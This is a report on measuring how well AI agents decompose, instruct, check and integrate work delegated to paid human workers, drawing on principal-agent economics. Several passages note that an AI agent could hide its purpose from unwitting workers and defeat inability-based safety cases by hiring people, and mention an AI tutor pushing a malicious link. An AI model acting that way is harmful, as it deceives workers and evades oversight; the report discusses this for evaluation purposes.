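# Measuring whether AI agents can specify, delegate and verify work done by people

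## Handing work to people and the four stages it involves

In AI-to-human delegation, an AI agent (an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal) gives part of its work to a person. Typically the agent finds that person through an online labour marketplace, sends written instructions, reviews the result and pays. Information-systems researchers study the tensions this causes at work, and lawyers study who is responsible for the outcome. People who evaluate AI systems care about delegation as a capability, because an agent that delegates well can finish jobs it could never do itself, and tests of the agent working alone will not reveal this.

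For example, an AI agent might have to report the opening hours of 300 shops and whether each one has a step-free entrance. It cannot visit the shops itself, so it pays local people $8 a visit to check and take photographs. If one visit per shop is enough, the survey costs $2,400.

### Why an AI agent would pay people

The obvious reason for an AI agent to hand work to a person is that the work needs someone physically present. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a legal paper on AI agents that hire through sites such as Fiverr and Upwork, Krook (2026) points out that the hired person can sense things for the agent as well as drive and carry, for example by reporting that food smells bad. This need may not last. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar treat human labour under AI direction as the first phase of a longer growth process, and that phase ends for most purposes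 once robots can do the physical work.

AI agents also lack a legal identity, and robots would not change that. Krook notes that the law treats an AI system as software or property, not as a legal person. Somebody else therefore has to provide the legal standing. When the AI agent running Andon Labs' San Francisco shop, Andon Market, picked two staff, Andon Labs became their formal employer (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Workers can provide legal standing too. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a survey of AI agents, lists access that depends on a person's identity among the things an AI agent can buy.

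*Task delegation from AI to humans* (Guggenberger, Lämmermann et al., 2023) describes a breast-screening system from the company Vara that classifies the mammograms it is confident about and refers the rest to a radiologist. Together they achieved higher sensitivity and specificity than either the AI or a radiologist alone. This success depends on choosing when to hand over a case, which is only one of the skills the shop survey requires. The radiologist already knows how to read a mammogram, so the system does not have to explain the task, and it does not have to judge whether the radiologist really looked.

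### Which party is the agent?

The word "agent" is confusing in this subject because computing and economics use it for opposite sides of the same transaction. In computing, the AI system is the agent. In economics, a principal engages an agent to perform a service on the principal's behalf, a definition that Guggenberger and colleagues take from Jensen and Meckling's 1976 paper on the theory of the firm. By that definition, the photographer in the shop survey is the agent and the AI agent is the principal. Ordinary and legal usage adds to the confusion. Krook defends the name "AI agent" on the ground that the system acts for its user, much as an estate agent acts for a landlord. All these usages are correct, so the AI agent is both its user's agent and the photographer's principal.

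To avoid confusion, this report uses *delegator* for whoever hands out the work, human or AI, and *worker* for the person who does a task for pay. It never shortens "AI agent" to "agent".

### Doing a job and getting it done

If the AI agent could visit the shop itself, it would see a three-centimetre sill at the door and decide whether that counts as a step. When it delegates the visit, it has to anticipate sills, write a rule for them, and later judge from someone else's photograph whether the worker applied the rule. This takes much the same knowledge, but the agent can use it only before and after the visit.

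A delegator can be good at delegating a job and bad at doing it, or the reverse. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework paper from Google DeepMind, cites evidence for both cases. In one type of reinforcement-learning system, a "Manager" module learns to set useful sub-goals for a "Worker" module without mastering the low-level actions itself. Research from aviation and medicine found that when one party is far more experienced than the other, the expert assumes knowledge that the junior lacks and gives an under-specified request. Neither example involves an AI agent hiring a stranger, since the two modules are parts of one system and the pilots and doctors were working with people in their own profession. Still, both give reason to measure delegation directly instead of inferring it from other scores.

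Because of this distinction, a common safety claim has a gap. An *inability argument* holds that a model is safe because tests show it lacks the capability to cause a given harm, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will probably rest on such arguments. *Safety Cases* (2024) lays out the standard structure, in which a red team (people who play the attacker) lists the strategies that could lead to the harm and designs "proxy tasks" to test for them. A model that attempts every proxy task alone may fail them all and still be able to cause the harm by paying someone to do the part it cannot.

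### The four stages

Delegation has four stages: decomposition, instruction, checking and integration. Finding workers and setting their pay also matter, but a test can hold both constant by giving every delegator the same pool of people and the same $8, so that differences in the result come from the four stages.

| Stage | Input | Output | A typical failure in the shop survey |
|---|---|---|---|
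| Decomposition | The goal, with its budget and deadline | A list of tasks, each small enough for one worker | No task covers the shops that display no opening hours |
| Instruction | One task from the list | A text that a stranger can act on, including what to send back | The text asks about "step-free access" without defining a step |
| Checking | The answers and photographs that workers send | A decision to accept, refuse or repeat each piece of work | The delegator accepts a photograph of the shop next door |
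| Integration | The accepted work | The finished report | A missing answer turns into "no step-free access" |

Decomposition includes deciding which parts of the work need a person. Many shops publish their hours online, and an AI agent that notices this can have workers check only the entrances at those shops. An agent that doesn't realize one visit can answer both questions might send separate workers for the hours and the entrance, and pay $4,800 instead of $2,400. The resulting report could still be flawless, so scoring only the finished product would miss the mistake.

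*Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) summarises crowdsourcing research that found sparse instructions leave workers guessing and dense ones overwhelm them. The study itself looked at how professionals write up long jobs for AI systems and for human colleagues. The professionals gave the AI exhaustive context but kept briefs for people short because human attention is limited. An AI agent that writes the kind of brief it usually receives would therefore write too much for people, though this is an untested guess.

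Checking has to deal with both honest mistakes and *shirking*, which means saving effort where the delegator cannot see it. For example, two workers may send in the same wrong hours, one after misreading the notice on the door and the other after staying home and making the hours up. A clearer instruction helps only with the misreading. A suspicious delegator can also make a *false rejection*, which means refusing work that the worker did properly. The worker then loses $8 for an honest visit, and the survey loses a good answer.

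Tomašev and colleagues propose planning around verification from the start. Under their rule of "contract-first decomposition", a delegator hands out a task only if it can verify the outcome precisely, and otherwise splits the task further until it can. In the survey, the rule would replace "Is this shop accessible?" with "Photograph the doorway with the ground in view", which is easier to verify. But splitting doesn't make every outcome verifiable. A photograph of the notice on the door confirms the posted hours, but the shop may keep different ones, and no smaller task can check that unless someone visits at closing time.

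Their paper names four ways to verify a result: direct inspection, a third-party audit, cryptographic proof, and a game in which several parties earn a reward for agreeing. Cryptography can prove that a program ran correctly, but not that a doorway has no step. To check physical work, the delegator has to inspect photographs, send a second person, or compare several people's answers. Each extra visit costs $8, so re-checking a tenth of the shops adds $240.

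Integration is more than clerical work, because it is when the delegator first sees all the results together. Two visitors may disagree about the same doorway. Some shops will have closed, and some answers will be wrong despite the checks. If 5% of the 300 entries are wrong, 15 will mislead somebody. A report that marks its unconfirmed entries is more useful than one that presents all 300 as equally certain.

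In practice, delegators return to earlier stages. If a batch of photographs is useless, the delegator should rewrite the instruction and sometimes revise the task list too. A test that allows only one pass will underrate a delegator that recovers well from a poor start.

### What kind of task it is

How hard each stage is depends on the job, and Tomašev and colleagues offer a taxonomy that describes jobs along seven axes. Two axes record whether the delegator and the recipient are human or AI, and they discuss AI-to-human delegation as well as human-to-AI and AI-to-AI. A third describes the task itself by eleven characteristics: complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, contextuality (how much background the task needs) and subjectivity. The other four are granularity, autonomy, monitoring and reciprocity (whether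 the parties also delegate to each other).

The shop survey is an easy case on most of these. Each visit is short and simple, needs little background, and is reversible in the sense that it can be repeated for another $8. Once "step" is defined, little depends on taste. The work is moderately easy to verify. An AI agent that does well on the survey has shown little about how it would handle a job such as commissioning a logo, where success is largely a matter of preference and a photograph can't show whether the work is good.

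Granularity and autonomy need particular care in a test because they shift work between the delegator and the worker. A worker asked to photograph one doorway only has to follow the instruction. A worker given a whole street and asked "Which of these shops can a wheelchair user enter?" also decomposes the task, decides what counts as a step, and probably does some of the checking. The result may well be better, but the credit belongs mostly to the worker, so two delegators are comparable only if they hand over tasks of similar breadth or if the scoring allows for the difference.

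The paper proposes the framework but includes no experiment showing that delegators who follow it do better. The framework is useful for measurement as a checklist of conditions that researchers should report when they run a test.

### What the workers know

An *unwitting worker* knows the task but not the larger goal it serves, or does not know that an AI system set it. The evidence so far is mainly about the second case. In an experiment with 196 people, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, found that performance and satisfaction both rose when an AI model delegated tasks to people, whether or not they knew about the delegation. This suggests that test designers need not worry much about workers who mistake the AI agent for a human manager, at least on similar tasks. The result does not cover workers who do not know what the work is for.

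A worker who doesn't know the purpose of a task cannot repair a bad instruction. Suppose the AI agent asks for "a photograph of the entrance" to a shop that has a step at the front and a ramp at the side. A worker who knows that the pictures are for a guide to step-free access will probably photograph the ramp too. One who doesn't will photograph only the step, and the report will be wrong. Because informed workers can make up for poor instructions, a test reveals more of the flaws in an agent's instructions when the workers don't know the purpose.

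Such a worker cannot object to the purpose either. Tomašev and colleagues observe that a harmful aim often becomes visible only when somebody combines the results of separate tasks, and a worker who did one of them never sees the combined result. Krook expects a hired person's criminal liability to depend on what that person knew, under the innocent agent principle. A worker's willingness to do a task is therefore weak evidence that the task was harmless, and any test of whether people refuse troubling requests has to record what they could have known.

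### How far the practice has come

In 2023 the idea was known mainly from a safety test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 turned to a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. By December 2026 the homepage of a marketplace open to AI agents, RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*, advertised more than 787,000 profiles and suggested inspecting a storefront as a sample job, which is very nearly the shop survey. (A profile is not the same thing as a person free this afternoon.)

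There is much less shared infrastructure than that number suggests. Zhu and Cai, whose September 2026 survey covers literature up to the end of August, found no general protocol that works across institutions for recruiting and paying people and for prioritising and verifying their work. They classify most of what they did find as escalation rather than full delegation. In escalation, the AI agent keeps the job and asks a person for a missing fact, an approval or a password.

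Parts of a protocol exist. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting AI applications to tools, lets a server ask the user for structured input, which the user can supply, refuse or cancel. Agent2Agent, a Google standard for exchanging work between AI agents, includes a task state for work that cannot continue without further input. Magentic-UI, a research prototype, has a person plan alongside AI agents and approve their riskier actions. All three were built for participants already involved in the task. Paying a stranger $8 for a photograph raises other problems, and Zhu and Cai list several, including consent, jurisdiction, the integrity of evidence, and disputes over pay. RentAHuman's interface handles some of this, with features such as applications and payment held in escrow, but Zhu and Cai class it as one marketplace's interface, not a general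 protocol.

Zhu and Cai describe their survey as critical, not systematic, so they may have missed something. If they are right, though, no common record exists of what an AI agent asked for, what came back and why the agent accepted the work, so researchers have to build one for each experiment. They also conclude that the range of actions available to AI agents has grown faster than the evidence that those actions succeed. For example, an AI agent can post 300 shop-visit tasks through a marketplace interface in minutes, even if all 300 sets of instructions leave a step undefined.

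## What principal-agent theory says a test should measure

Principal-agent theory is the branch of economics about paying someone for work that the payer cannot fully observe. Economists developed it for employers, insurers and shareholders, but its models describe the delegator only by what it can see, what it can pay and what it wants, so they fit an AI agent hiring strangers about as well as they fit a factory owner. Guggenberger and colleagues, who reviewed the literature and interviewed 13 experts, concluded that the theory's two central problems also apply to AI delegators. These are *hidden action*, which is what a worker does after accepting the job, and *hidden information*, which is what the worker is like beforehand.

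The theory is useful to a test designer mostly as a guide to what to record. Each of its main results depends on a few quantities, and an evaluator can record most of them.

### Effort that the delegator cannot see

The standard model of hidden action comes from Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*. A worker privately chooses an effort level, e. Effort and luck together produce an outcome, x, and the delegator sees only the outcome. It therefore has to find a pay rule, s(x), under which the worker will want to supply the right effort. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, gives a plain version in which the delegator does not mind risk. The delegator picks e and s(x) to maximise E[x − s(x) | e], the expected outcome less the pay, under two conditions:

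- E[u(s(x)) | e] − c(e) ≥ E[u(s(x)) | e′] − c(e′) for every other effort level e′, so that the worker prefers e.
- E[u(s(x)) | e] − c(e) ≥ U₀, so that the worker takes the job at all.

Here u is how much the worker values money, c(e) is how burdensome the worker finds effort e, and U₀ is the utility the worker could get elsewhere.

A delegator that could see effort would not need the first condition, because it could offer a flat fee for the agreed effort and pay nothing for less. *Agency loss* is the value lost because the delegator cannot see the worker's effort or information, compared with when it sees both.

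Holmström's 1979 paper gives an example in which a repairman's effort determines how long a machine can be expected to run before it breaks down. If the owner can see the effort, the repairman supplies 1 unit and the arrangement is worth 3/4, measured as the owner's profit plus half of the repairman's utility. If the owner sees only how long the machine runs, effort falls to 1/2 and the value to 9/16, an agency loss of a quarter of the original value. The owner could restore the effort by tying pay more closely to breakdowns, but breakdowns are partly luck, so the repairman would want compensation for the extra risk.

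Evaluators can estimate agency loss by running the same job twice. In one run, the delegator works normally. In the other, the evaluators also tell it truthfully who visited which shop and what they saw there. The evaluators assign values to right and wrong entries, and the loss is the difference in value between the two reports, after costs.

### When honest work pays

In the shop survey the worker chooses between just two actions, visiting the shop or inventing the answer. A real visit costs the worker c = $6 of effort and pays w = $8, for a gain of $2. An invented report costs nothing. If the delegator catches it with probability p and refuses to pay, the inventor expects (1 − p) × $8. Honest work pays at least as well when

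w − c ≥ (1 − p)w, which simplifies to p ≥ c/w = 6/8 = 0.75.

The delegator has to catch three out of four fabrications. The rate is this high because a worker caught cheating loses only the fee for work they never did.

Now suppose a cheat also loses future earnings worth L = $16, for instance because the delegator will not hire that person again for eight more visits at a $2 gain each. Inventing then yields (1 − p)w − pL, and the condition becomes

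p ≥ c/(w + L) = 6/24 = 0.25.

This p is the chance of catching an invention. Because a check can miss inventions, the delegator must check a larger share of visits than p. If a check catches 80% of inventions, that share is 0.25/0.8, or about 31%. In a survey of 300 shops, this means 94 second visits at $8 each, which add about $750 to the $2,400 cost. The $750 is an agency loss, since a delegator that could see who had visited would not spend it.

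Checks also go wrong in the other direction. Let f be the chance that an honest visit ends in a false rejection. An honest worker now expects w − c − f(w + L), and comparing this with the inventor's payoff gives

p − f ≥ c/(w + L).

So each percentage point increase in the false rejection rate, f, raises the detection rate the delegator needs by one percentage point. With L = $16, a delegator that rejects 5% of honest visits has to catch 30% of fabricated ones instead of 25%. Honest workers will also stop taking the job once f exceeds (w − c)/(w + L).

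| Future earnings a cheat loses (L) | Share of inventions to catch, with no false rejections | Visits to check, of 300 | Cost of checks | False-rejection rate at which honest workers leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 75% | 281 | $2,250 | 25% |
| $16 | 25% | 94 | $750 | 8.3% |
| $72 | 7.5% | 28 | $225 | 2.5% |

Holmström notes in a footnote that if the check is precise and penalties can be high, an arbitrarily small chance of checking will keep the worker honest. This is hard to use in practice, as the last column shows, because a delegator that relies on severe penalties must almost never penalise an honest person, and one that judges doorways from photographs will sometimes make mistakes.

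A test should therefore record the share of invented reports and the share of genuine visits that the delegator refuses. Evaluators can measure the first share only if they know which reports are invented, so they usually have to plant some. They also need w and L. Raising the fee to $12 lowers the first threshold from 75% to 50% without any improvement in checking, so a fair comparison between delegators requires holding pay fixed. Because workers respond to the detection rate they expect, it also helps to record what the instructions said about checks and to ask workers afterwards how likely they thought a check was.

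Harris and Raviv (1979) found no gain from monitoring a worker who does not mind risk, which seems to contradict the argument so far, since the shop worker above doesn't mind it. They found no gain because such a worker can bear the whole consequence of the outcome, as a tenant farmer does who pays a fixed rent and keeps the crop. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, point out that this solution fails when the delegator cannot observe the value of the work well enough, as in the survey, where a wrong entry looks just like a right one until somebody checks.

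### Which evidence is worth asking for

A delegator that wants proof of a visit should ask for evidence that a real visitor is more likely to produce than someone who made the visit up. The precise version of this idea is Holmström's *informativeness principle*, which holds that an extra signal is valuable if and only if it adds to the delegator's information about what the worker did.

In the two-action case of his Nobel lecture, the best pay rule satisfies

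1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ[1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x)],

where f_H(x) is the likelihood of seeing x after high effort, f_L(x) is its likelihood after low effort, and λ and μ are positive constants. Pay depends on the evidence only through the ratio of those two likelihoods. Suppose 95% of real visitors send a convincing photograph of the doorway and 20% of inventors manage to. The ratio is about 0.2, so the photograph strongly favours a real visit. The sentence "I went at three o'clock" costs nothing to type, and if both groups write it equally often, the ratio is 1 and the sentence is worthless.

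Information about luck is also useful. In an extension of the repairman example, the machine can also fail because of a component outside the repairman's control. For the same running time, the best contract then pays him more if that component caused the failure. In the survey, a worker may find the whole street closed by a burst water main. Reports from other workers on the same street would confirm this, and a delegator that ignores them will punish people for bad luck.

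Evaluators can compute this ratio for each item of evidence a delegator requests, using reports they know to be real or invented. They can then see whether the delegator's decisions follow the strong items or the weak ones.

A test shouldn't mark a delegator down for every signal it ignores. Holmström showed that an informative signal has some value if it is free, but not how much, and reading 300 cover notes takes time. Human employers also ignore useful signals. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* gives the example of chief executives, whose bonuses often take no account of how other firms in the industry did.

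### Which reports to check

A delegator that cannot check everything has to choose what to check. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied this choice when the hidden information is a fact rather than someone's effort. One party has a random income that nobody else can see without a costly audit. Under the best fixed rule, that party pays a constant sum whenever income is above a cut-off and is audited whenever income falls below it. Ordinary debt works this way, since a firm either pays what it owes or declares bankruptcy and opens its books. The audits target low reports because only those reduce the payment, and a firm gains nothing by overstating its income.

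The corresponding advice for the survey is to check claims that would profit a dishonest worker. If the delegator pays the full $8 for "this shop has closed down" and asks for no photograph, that answer is the easiest to fake for money. A claim for an extra $4 to cover a return trip is just as easy to fake. An evaluator should therefore record the cost of each check and the checking rate for each kind of report, since two delegators that both check 31% of visits may distribute those checks quite differently.

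Townsend also showed that a random rule can work better than the fixed one. If a contract audits low reports with a probability slightly below one, instead of always, a party with a high income still prefers to tell the truth because the risk of an audit remains large, and a party with a low income sometimes avoids the cost of an audit. Townsend calls this a major criticism of his own fixed rule. A test should therefore consider how predictable a delegator's checks are. If a delegator always checks the first 94 visits and the workers work out the pattern, the checks give them no reason to be honest about the other 206.

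A test should also measure whether the delegator does what it said it would. Once the threat of checks has made everybody honest, each further check looks like a waste of $8, so the delegator is tempted to skip it. Economic models often rule out this temptation by assumption. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, for instance, assume the delegator has "full commitment", meaning that it never changes the contract later, even when both sides would gain. Evaluators don't have to assume this of an AI agent, because they can observe its behaviour. They can compare the checking rate it announced with the rate it carried out, both early in the job and when the budget was nearly gone.

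### Parts of the job that nobody measures

Holmström and Milgrom considered a worker with several tasks, rather than one, competing for the same time. They found that rewarding one task can damage the others. If a delegator pays for quantity but can't measure quality, workers take time away from quality. If one of two tasks is essential and the delegator can't measure it at all, the best contract contains no performance pay for either. This helps explain why so many employees receive a fixed wage even when their employers can measure some of their work well.

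Holmström's lecture describes how Wells Fargo, an American bank, paid branch managers for selling extra products and tightened the sales goals over time. Some managers opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. In the Atlanta school system, where schools were judged by their test scores, an investigation of the 2009 tests found cheating at 44 of 56 schools.

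Suppose the survey's delegator examines every doorway photograph closely but never checks the opening hours. Workers will learn to take excellent photographs and may copy the hours from an old web page, but the delegator's acceptance records would show no problem. Evaluators therefore need to independently measure the parts that the delegator does not check, ideally before and after it introduces a bonus or a new check.

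Holmström and Milgrom also conclude that when two people share the work, one should get the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the hard-to-measure tasks, even if the two are equally able. The delegator can then reward the first person by results without drawing the second person's effort away from the hard-to-measure tasks. A photograph of a doorway is easy to check, but asking the staff whether they keep a portable ramp leaves no evidence, so by this rule a different person should ask. Sending a second person to every shop would double the travel cost, which their analysis leaves out. For cheap, short jobs like this, combining the tasks is probably right. A test should record how a delegator groups tasks and what the grouping costs, without assuming that separation is better.

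### Workers who are not all alike

The delegator may not know how workers differ before they accept the job. The terms of an offer can then attract the wrong people, a problem economists call *adverse selection*.

The survey's 25% threshold is vulnerable to this because it assumes that a visit costs every worker $6. For someone who lives across town, a visit might cost $10, so they wouldn't make it for $8. But at p = 0.25, they can expect to gain 0.75 × $8 − 0.25 × $16 = $2 by accepting the job and inventing the answer. To keep such people out, the delegator must reduce the expected gain from inventing an answer to zero or less, which requires p ≥ w/(w + L) = 1/3. If checks catch 80% of inventions, the delegator must check 42% of visits instead of 31%, at a cost of $1,000.

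Some workers are also more careful than others. Guggenberger and colleagues note that an AI delegator must estimate how well a particular person will do a task, and know its own strengths, before it can sensibly decide who does what. Tomašev and colleagues call the general requirement trust calibration, which means matching the trust placed in a worker to that worker's real ability.

Both ideas give an evaluator something to measure. If the evaluators have tested each worker separately, they know the workers' true error rates. They can ask the delegator to predict those rates and compare its predictions with the true ones, or observe whether it checks the weaker workers more often. They also need the error rates to separate skill from luck, because a delegator that happens to draw the ten best people in the pool will look skilful. With small pools, this luck could easily hide a real difference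 between two AI agents.

### Cases that the instructions did not foresee

In the models above, the delegator can write down in advance what it will pay for. Economists call a contract *incomplete* when it leaves out something that later matters. The three-centimetre sill was one such omission, and a ramp that the staff bring out on request is another.

The worker may be the one who decides these cases. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates the right to decide (formal authority) from effective control over decisions (real authority), which depends on who has the information. The AI agent has formal authority over what counts as a step, but the worker at the door can see the sill. In the paper's model, giving a subordinate more real authority encourages initiative but reduces the delegator's control. The paper lists several things that increase a subordinate's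 real authority, including an overloaded superior and an urgent decision.

An AI agent can read 300 messages in a few minutes, so overload may matter less to it than to a human manager. If so, it could keep more control than a human would, and perhaps get less initiative from workers. Nobody has tested this in AI-to-human delegation, but a test would need only simple records. For each unforeseen case, evaluators can note whether the worker asked, who made the decision, how long the answer took, and whether the delegator decided similar cases the same way.

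A gap in the instructions can also leave a delegator with no basis for refusing to pay for bad work. In contract theory, a fact is "verifiable" if the parties can write an enforceable contract on it. A delegator may be quite sure that a photograph is useless because the ground isn't in view, but still have to pay because it never told the worker to include the ground. The share of refusals based on a criterion in the original instructions is therefore a good measure of instruction and checking together.

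### A delegator that hides its purpose

The basic model assumes that only the worker's effort is hidden. Both sides know each other's aims when they sign the contract. An AI agent that hides its purpose from workers violates that assumption.

Economists study this reversal in *informed-principal* models. The central idea is that workers can learn about a delegator from the offer itself, by considering who would make it. Suppose one delegator in a hundred has a purpose that workers would object to, and half of those delegators offer $40 for a photograph of a shop, compared with 5% of ordinary delegators. A worker who sees a $40 offer should raise their estimate of the chance of a bad purpose from 1% to about 9%. If both kinds of delegator offer $8, the worker learns nothing about their purpose from the fee.

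Evaluators who study whether workers object to a request should therefore save the whole offer as the worker saw it, including pay, deadline and any stated reason, and ask what the worker inferred from it. Otherwise they can't distinguish a worker who considered the purpose and found it acceptable from one who never thought about it. The second kind may be common. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from organisation theory for the range of instructions that people carry out without critical thought once they have accepted an authority. Workers in informed-principal models are more suspicious than people who follow instructions in this way.

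Secrecy also harms the delegator, because uninformed workers cannot correct bad instructions and may show less initiative. Aghion and Tirole did not model a secret purpose, but their argument suggests that workers with little information have little real authority and so show less initiative. Guggenberger and colleagues report, from earlier research, that people follow instructions more willingly when they understand the goals behind them. Evaluators would measure the loss of initiative by comparing how many useful things informed and uninformed workers do without being asked, such as photographing the ramp at the side door. An experiment described in a later section made this comparison with human requesters.

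### Deciding whether to check at all

A good checker may still choose not to check. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, published in March, model that choice, though for delegation in the opposite direction: a human employee hands a task to an AI system and decides how much effort, s, to spend on verifying the result. If the AI system succeeds with probability p_a, the employee succeeds with probability p_w, and checking catches an error with probability φ(s), then delegated work comes out right with probability

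p_a + (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × p_w.

The last term covers errors that the employee catches and then fixes by redoing the task.

In the basic model, the employee's best choice is always to do the whole task by hand, delegate it without checking, or delegate it and check, never a mixture of these. A tiny change in skill or in the effort required can therefore move somebody abruptly from one choice to another. The change is smoother if delegating gets steadily harder as more of the work is delegated. The employee bears the effort of checking while the employer suffers most from mistakes, so a rational employee may check less than the employer would like. A better AI system can make results worse, because it can lead people who are poor at checking to delegate.

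Huang and colleagues used 38 chest X-ray cases read by one clinician to show how real data could be used in the model. The clinician alone matched the expert labels on 44.7% of cases, the AI system alone on 36.8%, and the clinician with access to the AI system's output on 39.5%. From these figures, they calculate that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI system's errors. They don't present this as evidence for the model, and the sample is too small to provide any, since the difference between 36.8% and 39.5% is a single case. Estimating how well someone checks an AI system's work requires more data than this.

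The model needs some changes to fit an AI agent that hires people. The agent cannot do the shop visit itself, so it can only choose whether to check the work, and fixing an error means paying for another visit. A check is worth less when workers make fewer errors, so a delegator with excellent workers may be right to check very little. An evaluator who tests only one price and one error rate could mistake this for carelessness. Evaluators would learn more by varying both and recording whether the checking rate changes.

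The formula also shows that deterring invention and correcting mistakes require different amounts of checking. Suppose honest visitors get 10% of entries wrong, and checks catch these mistakes 80% of the time as well. Checking 31% of visits is enough to make inventing entries unprofitable when L is $16, but it finds only a quarter of the 30 honest mistakes. If repeat visits are right 90% of the time, about 23 wrong entries remain. Evaluators should report the two effects separately.

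### Where the theory fits badly

Many people would visit the shop even if nobody checked. Holmström allows for this in his lecture, where effort is unpleasant only beyond some base level and a worker may feel a moral dislike of manipulating the results. If inventing an answer feels as bad as losing m dollars, the honesty condition becomes p ≥ (c − m)/(w + L). At m = $3 the threshold falls from 25% to 12.5%, and at m = $6 the delegator need not check anyone. A delegator that never checks could then receive 300 honest visits, and a careless evaluator would credit the delegator for the workers' honesty. To avoid this, evaluators should measure, as a baseline, how often workers from the same pool shirk when they know nobody will check.

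Workers' motivation may also depend on whether the delegator is a person or an AI. Guggenberger and colleagues identify people's attitude to an AI delegator as a cause of hidden action that doesn't arise when people delegate to each other. One expert they interviewed said that people worry less about the consequences of neglecting a task when the supervisor is an AI system, which corresponds to a smaller L in the model. This is one expert's impression, but a test could examine it by varying what workers believe about the delegator.

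L helps little in one-off jobs. A worker who will never work for the delegator again has no future earnings from it to lose, so the threshold moves back towards 75% unless the platform keeps a rating that other delegators can see. The delegator also has no time to learn who is reliable. It is therefore risky to generalise to one-off jobs from experiments that recruit from a standing panel of research participants, who may care about keeping their place on the panel. Evaluators should record whether workers expected more work and how a refusal would affect their rating.

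The theory's assumptions about the delegator are the hardest part to accept. The models assume that the delegator keeps whatever is left after paying the worker. An AI agent typically spends its user's money and keeps nothing, so evaluators should calculate agency loss from the user's point of view. The models also assume that the delegator optimises consistently. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) makes the same assumption about people who delegate to AI, but concedes that it rarely holds for systems built on neural networks, whose preferences may be inconsistent and may change with context. The paper defends the assumption partly because it provides a benchmark for rational delegation.

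The 31% checking rate is a standard for comparison, not a prediction of what an AI agent will do. Because behaviour may vary with context, evaluators also have to repeat the test and look at how much the checking rate varies. An AI agent that checks 60% of visits in half of its runs and 2% in the other half averages 31%, but in half of its surveys workers gain more by cheating than by working honestly.

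## A score for each stage

A delegator can do one stage of the work well and the next badly, so each stage needs its own score. *SearchSwarm* (2026), a paper on AI models that pass research subtasks to other AI models, divides the job in a similar way, into scoping the subtasks, giving the recipient enough context to work independently, and integrating the results. That list leaves out checking the work, which matters more when the recipients are strangers paid per visit.

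To score each stage fairly, evaluators have to give every delegator the same input: the same goal to split into tasks, the same task to write instructions for, the same reports to check and the same accepted answers to combine. If each delegator writes instructions for its own task list, a poor list will lower its instruction score too.

| Stage | Measure | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Coverage | Requirements that some task meets ÷ all requirements |
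| Decomposition | Dependencies | Correct links ÷ links the delegator drew, and correct links ÷ links the job needs |
| Decomposition | Self-contained tasks | Tasks a worker can do without further context ÷ all tasks |
| Decomposition | Relative cost | Cost of the plan ÷ cost of the cheapest adequate plan |
| Instruction | First-attempt success | Competent, willing workers who succeed first time ÷ all who try |
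| Instruction | Questions | Clarifying questions ÷ workers |
| Checking | Detection rate | Bad reports caught ÷ all bad reports, separately for shirking and honest error |
| Checking | False-rejection rate | Good reports refused ÷ all good reports |
| Integration | Accuracy | Entries handled correctly, given the inputs ÷ all entries |
| Integration | Problems noticed | Conflicts and gaps flagged ÷ conflicts and gaps planted |

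### Decomposition

Evaluators should write the list of requirements before they see any delegator's plan. For the shop survey, the list might be the posted hours, the main entrance, any side entrance, a rule for shops that display no hours, and a way to confirm closures. A plan that only includes photographing the main entrance and the hours posted there meets two of the five requirements, so its coverage is 40%.

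Some requirements matter much more than others. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini split questions into subtasks, send the ones it was unsure of to paid crowd workers, and combine the answers. One question was whether an AI tutor was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, during which it tried to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini produced ten subtasks about gardening, such as weeds and keeping cats away, and none about the tutor's behaviour. Every final answer was wrong on all three sets of deception questions, though no set had more than ten questions.

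That plan covered the conversation thoroughly but missed the one question that mattered. Evaluators should therefore mark the requirements that decide the result and report their coverage separately. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues similarly suggest requiring each of the delegator's decompositions to include the step that determines the final answer.

For dependencies, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Work Agents*, an October 2026 survey of AI systems that do digital work, list a benchmark that already scores them. Workspace-Bench uses an "edge F1" for the links between files. F1 combines precision, P (the share of the drawn links that are correct), with recall, R (the share of the needed links that the delegator drew):

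F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

In the shop survey, somebody has to read the posted hours before a worker can visit at closing time. Suppose the job needs ten such links between tasks and the delegator draws eight, six of them correct. Then precision is 75%, recall is 60% and F1 is 67%. Reporting precision and recall alongside F1 is useful because a missing link can send a worker to a shop at the wrong hour, while an unnecessary one only causes a delay. Different plans can be good, so the reference should include only links that any adequate plan would need.

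Expert readers can judge whether tasks are self-contained. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from 322 real jobs on the Upwork marketplace. Experienced freelancers read each job post, without the client's later messages, and labelled whether it gave enough context to complete the job as written. Evaluators can have experts label a delegator's task list in the same way, but should ask them whether a worker could do each task if somebody wrote it up well. This keeps the score separate from the instruction score. For example, "Check that the ramp is still there" fails if only the previous visitor knows where the ramp was.

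Relative cost catches plans that are complete but wasteful, such as the $4,800 plan with two visits per shop, which scores 2.

### Instruction

The instruction score is meant to measure the written instruction, so the workers who test it must be able and willing to do the job. Evaluators can make sure workers are able by choosing people who have already done similar visits correctly from a well-tested instruction. They can remove most of the incentive to shirk by confirming that each visit took place and paying for every one that did.

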